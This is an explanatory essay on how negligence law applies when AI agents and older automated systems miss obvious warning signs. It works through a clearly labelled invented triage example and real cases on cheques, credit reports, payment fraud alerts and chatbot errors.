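# Negligence when an AI agent misses obvious warning signs

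## What negligence requires and what counts as an obvious warning sign

Negligence is the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take proper care. Courts developed it for human conduct, such as a driver failing to look or a doctor failing to ask. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step, now do some of the work people do, such as sorting patients by urgency, paying invoices, reviewing documents and driving cars. People expect a worker in these jobs to spot trouble. When an agent misses it and harm results, a court has to decide whose carelessness, if anyone's, caused the harm.

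In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI agent on its telephone line to decide how soon callers need care. A man calls with crushing chest pain that is spreading to his arm. The agent tells him to wait for an appointment the next day, and he has a heart attack. Almost any triage nurse (a nurse who sorts patients by urgency) would have sent an ambulance.

The clinic's figures, also invented, make the case harder than it looks. Of every 1,000 callers with a true emergency, nurses miss 60, a miss rate of 6%, and the agent misses 40, or 4%. But 15 of the agent's misses are textbook cases like this one, and nurses taking those same 15 calls would miss 1.

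| Misses per 1,000 true emergencies (invented) | Nurses | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 15 textbook cases that the agent misses | 1 | 15 |
| All other emergencies | 59 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

So the clinic's patients as a group are safer with the agent. But in 14 of every 1,000 emergencies, including that of the man with chest pain, the agent gives the wrong advice when a nurse would have given the right advice.

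### What the caller has to prove

A claimant in negligence has to prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm. The claimant only has to show that each is more likely than not.

A receptionist's mistake is a close human parallel. In May 2010 Michael Darnley, aged 26, went to a hospital emergency department in south London after a blow to the head. He told the receptionist he felt as if he was about to collapse. She told him he would wait up to four or five hours, but a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at his mother's house, and reached surgery too late to avoid permanent brain damage. He lost at trial and on appeal, but the UK Supreme Court reversed both decisions in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018).

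The Supreme Court thought the duty of care was an old one, not the new head of liability for hospitals that the judges below had worried about creating. Whoever runs a casualty department must take reasonable care not to injure the people who come to it for help, and misleading information can injure them. The duty was the same whether the hospital put a receptionist or a clinician at the desk. A clinic that puts software there would seem to have no better argument for escaping the duty.

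Most of the difficulty lies in breach, which means conduct that falls below the standard of care, the level of care against which a court measures it. For Darnley's receptionist, that was the care of "an averagely competent and well-informed person" doing her job, which did not include giving medical advice. The trial judge found that Darnley's symptoms did not require reception staff to fetch a nurse at once, so the only fault was giving the wrong waiting time. The triage agent is in a worse position because its whole job is to recognise urgent symptoms. The UK Supreme Court also accepted that the "colossal pressure" on emergency departments will often count in the staff's favour when a court considers breach, but that probably does little to help an agent that isn't dealing with a crowded waiting room.

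Causation has two parts. First, the caller must show that he would not have suffered the harm but for the breach. Here that means showing that, with the right advice, he would have called an ambulance and been treated in time to avoid at least some of the damage. Darnley won this point because the trial judge had found that he would have stayed if told the truth, and that earlier surgery would have led to a near-full recovery. Second, the harm must be a foreseeable result of the breach and not too remote from it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, finds it a weak defence that the AI model's own unpredictable behaviour broke the chain of causation. A developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the precise error was not.

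The last element is damage, without which there is no claim. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a fine, but nobody can sue for negligence. Likewise, some of the agent's 40 misses will lead to no claim because the caller recovers or goes to hospital anyway.

### The reasonable person and the competent professional

The usual measure of care is the "reasonable person", an imagined person of ordinary prudence. In 1856 an English judge gave the classic definition of negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not. In that case, a fire plug on a water main had sprung a leak in an extraordinary frost and flooded a house. The water company won because it had guarded against the frosts that experience would lead a prudent person to expect, and the winter of 1855 was far more severe.

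The test is objective. Law teachers illustrate this with *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to his neighbour's cottages. Damp hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and people warned him for five weeks that this rick might. He had insured his stock, and he answered that "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the rick, which may have made things worse. The rick caught fire and the cottages burned down.

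Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because a man should not be liable for the misfortune of being less than brilliant. The court rejected this argument because a standard based on each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" and so would provide no rule at all. It instead required the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

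American courts take the same approach, with few exceptions. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) lists the main ones: courts compare a child with a reasonable child of that age, a blind person with a reasonable blind person, and a doctor with a reasonable doctor. They generally make no allowance for cognitive disability. The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the ordinary adult standard to a teenage girl who functioned at the level of a preschooler. This rule is harsh on the defendant, but it protects the injured person, whose injury is the same whatever the reason for the mistake. It also suggests that "the agent did as well as its training allowed" would be a poor defence for anybody.

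The law expects more skill from experts than from ordinary members of the public. A triage nurse must show the skill of a competent triage nurse. Choi explains that in medicine and law, American courts generally define that skill by what the profession does. A doctor is liable for departing from an established custom of practice, but may follow a minority school of thought where the profession has several. English law also looks to the standards of competent members of the profession, with the help of expert evidence.

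Outside the professions, custom carries less weight. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), from the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges north along the Atlantic coast. The masters of four other tows had a weather report, or followed the example of one who did, and took shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs continued past it and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Their radio sets belonged to the masters and were not working, so nobody on board heard the forecasts. Only one line routinely equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could fairly say that most of the trade did no better.

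Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but never settles the matter, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A working radio cost little and gave crews warnings they could get in no other way. Similarly, a court could find the triage clinic's safeguards inadequate even if the clinic shows that every other clinic in the region runs the same agent with the same safeguards.

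### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Fifteen years later the same judge put his reasoning into algebra. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour after the man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happened (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

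B < P × L

The Hand formula compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (P × L). CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in an open casebook for law students, warns that failing to take a precaution does not always lead to a finding of negligence, even when the burden is less than P × L. It describes the formula as little more than a common-sense weighing of risk against the trouble of preventing it.

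The formula still helps show what a claim against the clinic would depend on. Suppose the clinic could add a fixed rule that passes any caller with textbook symptoms to a nurse. The nurse would miss 1 of the 15 cases that the agent now misses, so the rule would prevent 14 misses per 1,000 emergencies, which makes P 0.014 per emergency. If each of those misses costs $100,000 on average (another invented figure), P × L is $1,400 per emergency, and leaving the rule out is negligent if B, the cost of running it, is less than that. B has to include the nurse's time on callers whose chest pain turns out to be indigestion, and there may be many of them.

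The formula fits a decision like that one, where somebody could have stopped to compare costs, but it fits a momentary lapse badly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, generally favours the formula but describes it as "often awkward" when the complaint is that someone failed to notice a danger. In such cases it is better to ask directly what a reasonably careful person would have done.

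Across four experiments, Jaeger found that lay participants consistently judged reasonableness by how other people behave, and never by whether a precaution was worth its cost. Since American juries usually decide whether conduct was reasonable, a clinic that defends itself in an American court with a cost-benefit calculation may not be addressing the standard the jurors use.

### What a red flag does

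A red flag is a fact, available at the time, that would make a competent person in the role stop, ask or refer the matter to someone else. In law, its presence means that the defendant not only could have known the fact but should have acted on it.

Cases about dangerous premises show this most plainly. Kansas courts (2023) require a business to warn of dangers it knows about or should know about, including any that have lasted long enough for reasonable care to find them. The Tennessee Supreme Court (2025) applied similar reasoning to a man who fell on a pedestrian bridge with microbial growth on it. The growth was a continuing condition that pointed to the danger, so the owner had "constructive notice", which means the court treated the owner as if it had known. The claimant did not have to prove that anyone actually knew. This is useful when a machine misses the warning sign, since a court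 need not settle whether a triage agent "knew" that the caller might be having a heart attack if a competent listener would have acted on what he said.

The *Restatement* only partly answers how many competent people would have to notice a fact before it becomes a red flag. It gives the example of a pedestrian who slips on a banana peel she did not see. If the vast majority of people would have seen it, a finding that she was negligent is "obligatory". Jaeger asks about the harder case in which only a quarter would have. She was not careless if the reasonable person is average, but she was if the reasonable person is closer to the most careful tenth of the community.

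The agent's miss on the chest-pain call falls short of reasonable care under either reading of the reasonable person standard, because nurses would catch 14 of the 15 textbook cases. It is an obvious miss, meaning a failure to act on a red flag that nearly every competent person in the role would have acted on. Some of the agent's other 25 misses may involve symptoms that half of all nurses would have let pass, and the result in those cases could depend on which kind of reasonable person the court has in mind.

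### Who can be the defendant

An AI agent cannot be sued. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The taskforce is industry-led, and courts have often cited its earlier statements. Whittaker (2026), who sat on its expert group, summarises the position in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*: AI is not a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on a human being or an organisation.

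Four parties are the main candidates for liability. The developer built or trained the system. The deployer, here the clinic, used it on its own patients. A human reviewer, such as a nurse who reads through the day's calls, may have had the job of checking its output. The user is whoever relies on the system. In the triage case that is the injured man, but in other settings it could be an accountant or the owner of a self-driving car, whose carelessness harms somebody else. According to Whittaker, English law is likely to hold a careless user liable for foreseeable harm, and also the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model will usually escape liability for uses it could not foresee. A hospital trust cannot pass its duty to patients on to a software supplier and then blame a defect in the software.

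There are other routes to compensation besides negligence. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. In English law it covers an employee's careless use of AI but not an AI agent's own errors, because only a legal person can commit the wrong. Strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was. Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, but in England it probably does not yet cover pure software.

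Whether a negligence claim succeeds also depends on the kind of loss. The man with the heart attack has a physical injury, so he can claim lost wages and medical bills along with it. Many legal systems are much less willing to allow claims for purely financial loss. Choi notes that American courts often dismiss them, partly because financial losses can spread without limit and the parties could have settled the risk by contract. Professional malpractice is an exception, and a minority of courts allow recovery if they can confine it in some identifiable way. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, a law firm's note on the draft Legal Statement, the elements of negligence in England are the same for both kinds of loss, but a duty of care is harder to establish when the loss is purely financial.

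This restriction matters for agents that handle payments. Suppose an agent pays an invoice even though the supplier's bank details changed the day before, a change any bookkeeper would have checked, and the money goes to a fraudster. The warning sign was as obvious as the one missed on the clinic's telephone line, yet the company that lost the money may have to rely on its contract with the developer, and an outsider with no contract may have no claim.

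The chest-pain call contains two warning signs. One is what the man said, which only the agent heard. The other is the pattern of 15 textbook misses in every 1,000 emergencies, which the clinic and the developer could have found by testing. Depending on which sign it considers, a court will examine either the agent's performance on the call or what people did months earlier. The standard for judging that conduct is just as unsettled. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes comparing a sufficiently safe machine with a reasonable person, and eventually comparing people with machines. Even where the injury is physical, the law therefore has to settle whose conduct to judge and whether to compare it with that of a reasonable person, a competent professional, another AI or some mix of them.

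## How the law has treated older automated tools that missed something

American courts were deciding who pays when a machine misses something decades before AI agents existed. By the 1980s banks were paying cheques that no employee had looked at, and credit bureaus were using software to match people with their debts. Legislators wrote special rules for some of these systems, so most of the cases apply a statute rather than ordinary negligence law. But the statutes use similar terms ("ordinary care", "reasonable procedures", "reasonable steps"), and judges applying them had to decide, as with the triage clinic, how to treat a system that worked well enough overall but missed something a person would probably have caught.

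### Cheques that nobody looks at

In early 1985 an employee of Zapata Corporation stole blank cheques from the company and forged many of them, mostly for $150 to $800 each. Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank paid them from March to July. The forgeries appeared on Zapata's bank statements from early April, but the company did not examine the statements closely until July. By then the bank had paid out $109,247.16.

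A bank normally has to repay a customer for a forged cheque. But under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states enact with small variations, a customer who neglects its statements cannot recover for later forgeries by the same person unless it proves that the bank was careless too. The bank therefore had to repay the cheques it cleared before 25 April, and to recover the rest Zapata had to show that the bank had not used "ordinary care".

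In *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation*, Judge Breyer (1988) upheld the judgment for a bank that did not check the signature on every cheque. Its staff checked all cheques for more than $1,000. Between $100 and $1,000, they checked those they had a reason to suspect, such as a warning from the customer or an account without enough money in it, and a random 1% of the others. The bank paid the remaining cheques without anyone looking at them. Most American banks worked the same way, and most set the limit above which they checked every signature at $2,500 or more. The bank saved about $125,000 a year by no longer inspecting every cheque. Its losses from forgery had been $10,000 to $15,000 a year under the old system, and a feasibility study by one of its vice-presidents predicted the same under the new one.

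In the Hand formula, the burden of the precaution, B, was $125,000 a year, and on the evidence the extra loss from leaving it out, P × L, was close to nothing. Zapata argued that the bank's savings were irrelevant. Breyer disagreed, citing *Carroll Towing* and giving the example that nobody lines the bottom of the Grand Canyon with soft nets. Even if the new system did miss more forgeries, Zapata would have had to show that the extra loss was unreasonable compared with the savings.

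The $10,000 to $15,000 was only the bank's own loss, and the rule in dispute moves some losses from banks to customers. The forgeries against Zapata alone came to more than seven times the higher figure in five months. A count that included customers' losses might have looked much worse for the bank, but Zapata, which had the burden of proof, did not offer one.

Breyer accepted that a whole industry's practice can be careless, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, in which tugs lacked working radios. But the customer has to prove it, because the Code presumes that general banking usage is ordinary care. He also distinguished some cases that banks had lost. One of those banks examined no cheque under $5,000, and another examined no cheques at all, though the forgeries were conspicuous. So the sampling and the triggers for a closer look probably helped Zapata's bank, even though they caught none of these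 forgeries in time.

Two years later the Code's drafters included the point in section 3-103, which defines ordinary care for a business as observing the reasonable commercial standards of its trade and area. For a bank that processes cheques by automated means, those standards "do not require the bank to examine the instrument", in the wording that the New York State Senate's *S4608* (2015) proposed for New York. The exemption applies only if the bank followed its own prescribed procedures and those procedures do not vary unreasonably from general banking usage. An official comment on a neighbouring section says the drafters wanted to reject decisions that treated failure to look at the cheque as negligence in itself. Under another comment, customers may still prove that a bank's procedures are unreasonable, arbitrary or unfair.

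Breyer's reasoning therefore survives in most states as legislation, but the revised Code changed who bears the loss when both the bank and its customer were careless. In 1988 the bank bore all of it, whereas a court now divides it according to how much each side's carelessness contributed. The definition does not guarantee that a bank will win. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent one dispute over forged cheques back to the trial court because the record did not show whether NationsBank had used ordinary care.

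No legislature has written a similar rule for telephone triage, and it seems doubtful that a court would create one. The triage clinic could argue for it on the grounds that its agent misses fewer emergencies than nurses do, costs less, and does what other clinics' agents do. But Zapata received monthly proof of the forgeries and had weeks to stop them, while the man with chest pain had only the agent's advice. The exemption for banks also covers losses of money, which a court can later reallocate.

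### Credit files that match the wrong person

Credit bureaus once had better legal protection than banks. *The Standard of Care in the Credit Industry*, a 1984 note by Daily, a law student, describes how earlier courts handled lawsuits over false credit reports. People usually sued for defamation, but judges gave the bureaus a "conditional privilege" because merchants depended on their reports. A person whose file was wrong had to prove malice, so consumers bore most of the harm from honest mistakes.

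Congress changed this in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Industry spokesmen had argued that faulty reports injured few people compared with the number of reports issued. William Proxmire, the senator behind the Act, countered that with more than 100 million reports a year, an error rate of 1% could still affect a million people. The Act requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This standard is stricter than ordinary care, but it does not make a bureau liable for every error.

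In an early case, William Daniel Thompson Jr. left a bill of $77.25 unpaid at a jeweller's in San Antonio. The local credit bureau, the San Antonio Retail Merchants Association, recorded the debt on its computer without his Social Security number. The entry later ended up in the file of a different man, William Douglas Thompson III, and Gulf Oil and the retailer Montgomery Ward then refused him credit. According to Quimbee's *Thompson v. San Antonio Retail Merchants Association*, a case brief for law students, a manager said that the Social Security number was the most important item in any file. The bureau ran no audits to check that the numbers were right.

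The trial judge awarded Thompson $10,000 for humiliation and distress, plus his lawyer's fees, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the award in 1982. The court found the bureau negligent in two ways. The bureau had programmed its computer to add information to a file automatically, without requiring a minimum number of matching details. It also had no reasonable procedure for discovering, when it revised the file, that the two men's Social Security numbers differed. The court did not have to decide whether the computer was careless, because people had chosen the matching rule and chosen not to audit it.

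The same court later confirmed that the Act does not impose strict liability. In *Sepulvado v. CSC Credit Services, Inc*, Judge DeMoss (1998) cited *Thompson* for the rule that a claimant must show a negligent or wilful failure to use reasonable procedures. CSC had reported that the Sepulvados' debt of $12,333, from a 1988 foreclosure, was "assigned" to it in March 1994. Another company recorded that as an "open date" of March 1994, and the mortgage lender thought the couple had taken out a new loan and immediately defaulted. The court thought CSC's entry was incomplete but not misleading, and the Sepulvados lost.

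Sandra Cortez's case involved a more obvious miss. In March 2005 she went to buy a car in Colorado with a very good credit score of about 760. The credit report that Trans Union sent to the dealer listed her name as a match for one on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The woman on the list was Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in June 1971, but Trans Union's own file recorded Cortez as Sandra Jean Cortez, born in May 1944.

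Trans Union had Cortez's birth date but did not use it. For this product, it sent only a name to an outside vendor, even when it knew more about the person, and it reported a "match" whenever two names were similar, without comparing anything else. The dealership's finance manager had never seen such an alert before, but when he looked up the list himself, he planned to compare names first and then birth dates. He told Cortez he would have to check with the FBI, and she spent hours at the dealership.

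In *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), Trans Union argued that it had merely passed on government information and that "match" meant "possible match". Chief Judge McKee, writing for the Third Circuit, rejected both arguments. The alert did not include the word "possible", and a jury could conclude that comparing birth dates was a reasonable step. The test he applied is close to the Hand formula, but he stressed that "maximum possible accuracy" requires more than allowing for the possibility of accuracy. His reasoning on negligence did not depend on how often the product was right about other people.

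Cortez complained four times, once by telephone and three times in writing. Trans Union had a policy of never reinvestigating these alerts. In one reply, a form letter, it warned that it would treat her request as frivolous unless she gave an account name and number. In another, it told her that the information was not on her report, but it was still there when she tried to rent a flat in 2006. The jury found the original inaccuracy negligent and the failure to reinvestigate wilful. It awarded her $50,000 for actual harm and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive award to $100,000. Only wilful violations can support punitive damages under the Act, so Trans Union owed more for ignoring the complaints than for the faulty match.

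*Cortez* remains an authority. In 2022 the Third Circuit added that courts should judge whether a report is inaccurate or misleading as a reasonable reader would understand it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Third Circuit uses reasonable reader standard*, 2022). Companies that resell credit reports face similar claims. Hinshaw's *David Schultz Analyzes Ruling on Standing and Reasonable Procedures* (2026), a law firm's notice, describes a Virginia court that let a claim over a mixed credit file go forward against a reseller. The reseller could not defeat the claim at that early stage by saying it had relied on the credit bureaus' information.

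The practice may have been slower to change. According to a National Law Review article on an August 2020 lawsuit, Trans Union was apparently still matching people to the list by first and last name alone ten years after the appeal in *Cortez*.

By then another jury had found against the company. A car dealership had also received a false sanctions-list alert about Sergio Ramirez, and jurors found that Trans Union had wilfully failed to use reasonable procedures for everyone in his class action, according to *A Record FCRA Verdict Entered Against TransUnion*, a client alert from the law firm Vorys. In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed that result, ruling that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could sue in federal court for the inaccuracy, because their reports had gone to a business. The court found that the others had not been harmed enough to sue over it, since their false alerts had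 stayed in the bureau's computer.

### Payment alerts that nobody acts on

Unlike the software in the cheque and credit cases, banks' fraud-detection systems do give signs that something is wrong, sometimes a great many. Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases where nobody acted on those signs.

Patco Construction, a family business in Maine, used online banking at Ocean Bank mainly to pay wages. It made these payments on Fridays from its own office, and the largest had been under $37,000. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves who had the right passwords and the answers to Patco's security questions made six withdrawals worth $588,851. The first was for more than $56,000 and went to people Patco had never paid, from a device it had never used. The bank's software scored each transaction for risk. Patco's usual scores ran from 10 to 214, but the first withdrawal scored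 790, and the software's maker considered scores above 750 high risk. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores or alerted Patco. The bank recovered part of the money, leaving a loss of about $345,000.

A high score was supposed to make the system ask extra security questions. But the year before, the bank had lowered the amount that triggered those questions from $100,000 to $1, so customers answered them for nearly every payment, and a score of 790 had the same effect as a score of 10. Asking so often also gave criminals with keystroke-recording software many more chances to capture the answers.

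The legal test came from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers electronic transfers between businesses. A customer can bear the loss from a fraudulent payment if the bank followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure that the two had agreed on. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), named for Ocean Bank's successor, the First Circuit held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. It relied on the combination of the $1 threshold, the growing danger from keystroke recorders, and the lack of any human review or notice to the customer when the software flagged a suspicious payment. The bank could have reviewed such payments but chose not to. The court did not decide whether Patco had failed in its own duties, and the bank later settled by repaying the loss with interest.

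*Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) involved the same kind of fraud as the earlier example of the payment agent and the changed bank details. In 2018 Studco, a maker of metal building products, received an email that seemed to come from its steel supplier, giving new account details. Its staff sent four payments, worth about $559,000, to an account at a Virginia credit union. The payments named the supplier, but the account belonged to an individual unconnected to the supplier. The credit union's software generated a warning about the mismatch. But it generated hundreds or thousands of these warnings a day, many of them caused by trivial differences in how names were written, and nobody routinely reviewed them.

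The trial judge ruled for Studco, reasoning that the credit union would have discovered the mismatch if it had used due diligence, but the Fourth Circuit reversed. Under section 4A-207, a bank receiving a transfer may rely on the account number alone unless it actually knows that the name and the number belong to different people, and it has no duty to find out. A warning in a computer report that no employee had read did not count as actual knowledge, even if somebody could easily have read it. LexisNexis' *Does Automation Excuse Banks From Accepting Checks Through ATM Machines* (2018) had described the same provision as a "safe harbor" that the drafters allowed to promote automation. A duty to act on every mismatch would bring back the human review that the drafters wanted to make unnecessary.

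Under this rule, an institution that buys mismatch software and ignores it is as safe from liability as one that has no such software. An institution whose staff read the warnings is worse off than either, because it may learn of a problem and then have to act on it. That may be tolerable in a rule about who bears the loss on a misdirected payment, but it would be strange in a rule about ambulance calls.

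When an alert is itself the mistake, the claimant's case can also suffer if nobody read it. The *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025) describes a man who applied to rent a flat in Maryland and whose screening report listed a possible match with the Treasury's sanctions list. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit undid the certification of his class action because he had not shown that anyone at the property company had read and understood the entry.

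### Software that screens legal documents

Lawyers in American lawsuits must hand over relevant documents to the other side, but they may hold back privileged ones, such as legal advice to their client. When there are hundreds of thousands of emails to sort, they often use software. The software can miss a relevant email. It can also let a privileged one through, and the client may then lose the privilege.

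Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which Congress enacted in 2008, accidentally disclosing a privileged document does not waive the privilege if the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. According to the rule's explanatory note, a party that screens documents with advanced analytical software and linguistic tools may, depending on the circumstances, have met the first requirement. Lawyers do not have to review the documents again after handing them over, but the note says they must follow up any obvious indication that they disclosed something by mistake. A party that used a reasonable screening process can therefore still lose the privilege if it ignores such an indication.

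*Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, which a federal magistrate judge in Maryland decided a few months before the rule took effect, shows how much a court expects of the process. The defendants had searched for privileged documents with about 70 keywords and handed over 165 that they later wanted back. The judge did not hold the use of software against them. They lost the privilege because they could not explain how they had chosen the keywords or show that anyone had sampled the results to see what the search was missing.

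*Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) concerned software that helps lawyers find relevant documents. Lawyers label a set of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from their choices how to classify the rest. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck, in the federal trial court for Manhattan, approved a procedure that both sides had agreed on. He added that courts should not hold such software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human reviewers. He reasoned that parties would otherwise avoid it for fear that they would spend more arguing about it than it saved them.

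This is probably the most direct judicial statement on whether a machine should have to beat a person, but it carries limited weight because Peck was not dealing with a missed document and a magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other courts. He also had in mind that the parties could check quality by estimating recall, sampling the discarded documents and looking for suspicious gaps. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, or 100% minus the miss rate. The triage agent would easily pass a recall check, with 96% against the nurses' 94%. But recall counts every miss equally, so it would not reveal that the agent missed textbook cases.

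### Judging the item or judging the procedure

Almost all of these courts judged a procedure, even when the claimant complained about a single cheque, file or payment. The exception was the credit union's case, where the court asked what staff knew about particular payments.

| Claimant | Warning sign available | Software alert about it | What the court examined | Who won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
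| Zapata | Forged signatures | None | The bank's procedure for checking cheques | Bank |
| Thompson | Different Social Security numbers | None | The bureau's rules for matching and auditing | Thompson |
| Cortez | Different birth date and middle name | None | The bureau's procedure for matching | Cortez |
| Patco | Unusual device, amount and recipients | Yes, but nobody acted | The bank's security procedure as a whole | Patco, on this point |
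| Studco | Name did not fit the account | Yes, but nobody read it | The credit union's actual knowledge | Credit union |

The courts were mostly examining the same kind of thing, but their results differed partly because of statutory wording. "Maximum possible accuracy" is a harder standard for a defendant to meet than "ordinary care". The cost of detecting the problem also seems to matter. To catch Zapata's forgeries, the bank would have had to pay people to compare thousands of signatures by eye, work that an industry witness called tedious and said nobody liked. Trans Union already had Cortez's birth date in its computer and only had to compare it with another date. A competent clerk would have treated the 27-year gap as a red flag, and a line of code could have flagged it at almost no cost.

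A single error still matters as evidence about the procedure. McKee noted that courts disagree on how much an error proves under the credit reporting statute. Some require evidence beyond the error itself, some let a jury infer bad procedures from the error alone, and some make the bureau prove that its procedures were reasonable. He did not have to choose, because a report that contradicted the bureau's own records met all three standards.

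Whether an ignored alert hurts the defendant depends on the legal test. If the test is reasonableness, as in Patco's case, an unread alert is damaging because it shows that the danger was detectable and that the defendant had already paid for the means to detect it. The same alert may carry no weight under a test of actual knowledge. Ordinary negligence covers what a defendant should have known, so a clinic whose software scored the chest-pain call as high risk, but which assigned nobody to read the scores, would be closer to Ocean Bank than to the credit union. The volume of alerts would still matter. A score of 790 from a customer who normally stays below 214 is easier to act on than one name mismatch among a thousand, and a clinic whose software marked every third caller as urgent would have a better excuse for missing one.

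Zapata's bank also sorted its cheques by how much a mistake could cost and had people examine every one above $1,000. Breyer accepted that forgeries below that amount would get through unexamined. The clinic's agent, by contrast, handles crushing chest pain and a sore throat the same way and sends neither to a nurse, so even a court that looked only at the procedure could ask why the most dangerous calls got no closer look.

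## What courts have decided about AI systems so far

Courts have decided only a few cases about harm from modern AI, and no court seems to have ruled on how good an AI agent must be at spotting warning signs. Most of the systems were chatbots, which give answers but don't act on them, and the best-known trial concerned a driver-assistance feature. The rulings still matter for the triage clinic because judges have had to decide whether a company is responsible for what its system tells people and what a claimant must show to prove carelessness.

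### Wrong answers from chatbots

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within the 90 days, and did not get a refund.

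In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares as negligent misrepresentation, the branch of negligence that covers careless statements. A company has to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found on 14 February that Air Canada had not done so, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The loss was purely financial, which often defeats a negligence claim, but Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship.

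Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his, though commentators often attribute them to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

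Rivers did not describe the precautions that reasonable care would have required or ask how often the chatbot was right. Air Canada gave him no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's note *A Word of Caution* points out that it may not have used AI at all. So one wrong answer that contradicted the company's web page was enough for liability, at least against an airline that offered very little evidence. The triage clinic could bring test results showing that its agent has a lower miss rate than nurses do. But if its website told people with chest pain to call an ambulance, the agent's advice to wait until tomorrow would look a lot like the chatbot's mistake. In any case, a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

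A Georgia court demanded much more of the claimant. In 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. The lawsuit was more recent than the information available to that version of ChatGPT, which was a warning sign. Riehl knew about the cut-off and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, for defamation.

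Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit on 19 May 2025, the ABA Journal reported. The law professor Goldman quotes her reasoning in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Cason reasoned that negligence depended on the procedures "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have used, given the skill its profession normally exercises, and Walters had no evidence of what those were. He argued instead that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes make things up. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took".

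On that reasoning, the man with chest pain could not win just by showing that the clinic knew its agent missed 40 emergencies in every 1,000. He would need evidence that a careful clinic would have acted differently, such as by sending every caller with textbook symptoms to a nurse. That requirement seems fair, and in his case it is not very hard to meet.

*Walters* is a weak precedent, though, because Cason also had other grounds for ruling against Walters. She held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated disclaimers, would not have taken the output as fact. Walters was a public figure who could not show that OpenAI had acted with "actual malice", and he conceded that he had suffered no loss. He also did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading". Goldman worries about judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company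 that dominant more or less sets the standard and will probably always meet it. On this point, Cason's wording is closer to the rule for doctors than to *The T.J. Hooper*, where following the rest of the trade was no defence.

Disclaimers helped Google less in Germany, where a court held the company liable in June 2026 for the summaries its AI writes in answer to searches. In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check the summaries for themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On this account, the court focused on whose statement the summary was, and how much care Google had taken seems not to have mattered. Writing that month, Schneier did not assume that the ruling would hold.

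He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. At more than 5 trillion searches a year, that would be 16,000 wrong summaries a second, though this is probably too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Cason thought that a developer could not operate under a rule that made it pay for every error. Schneier would be happy if such a rule forced Google to make harmful errors exceedingly rare.

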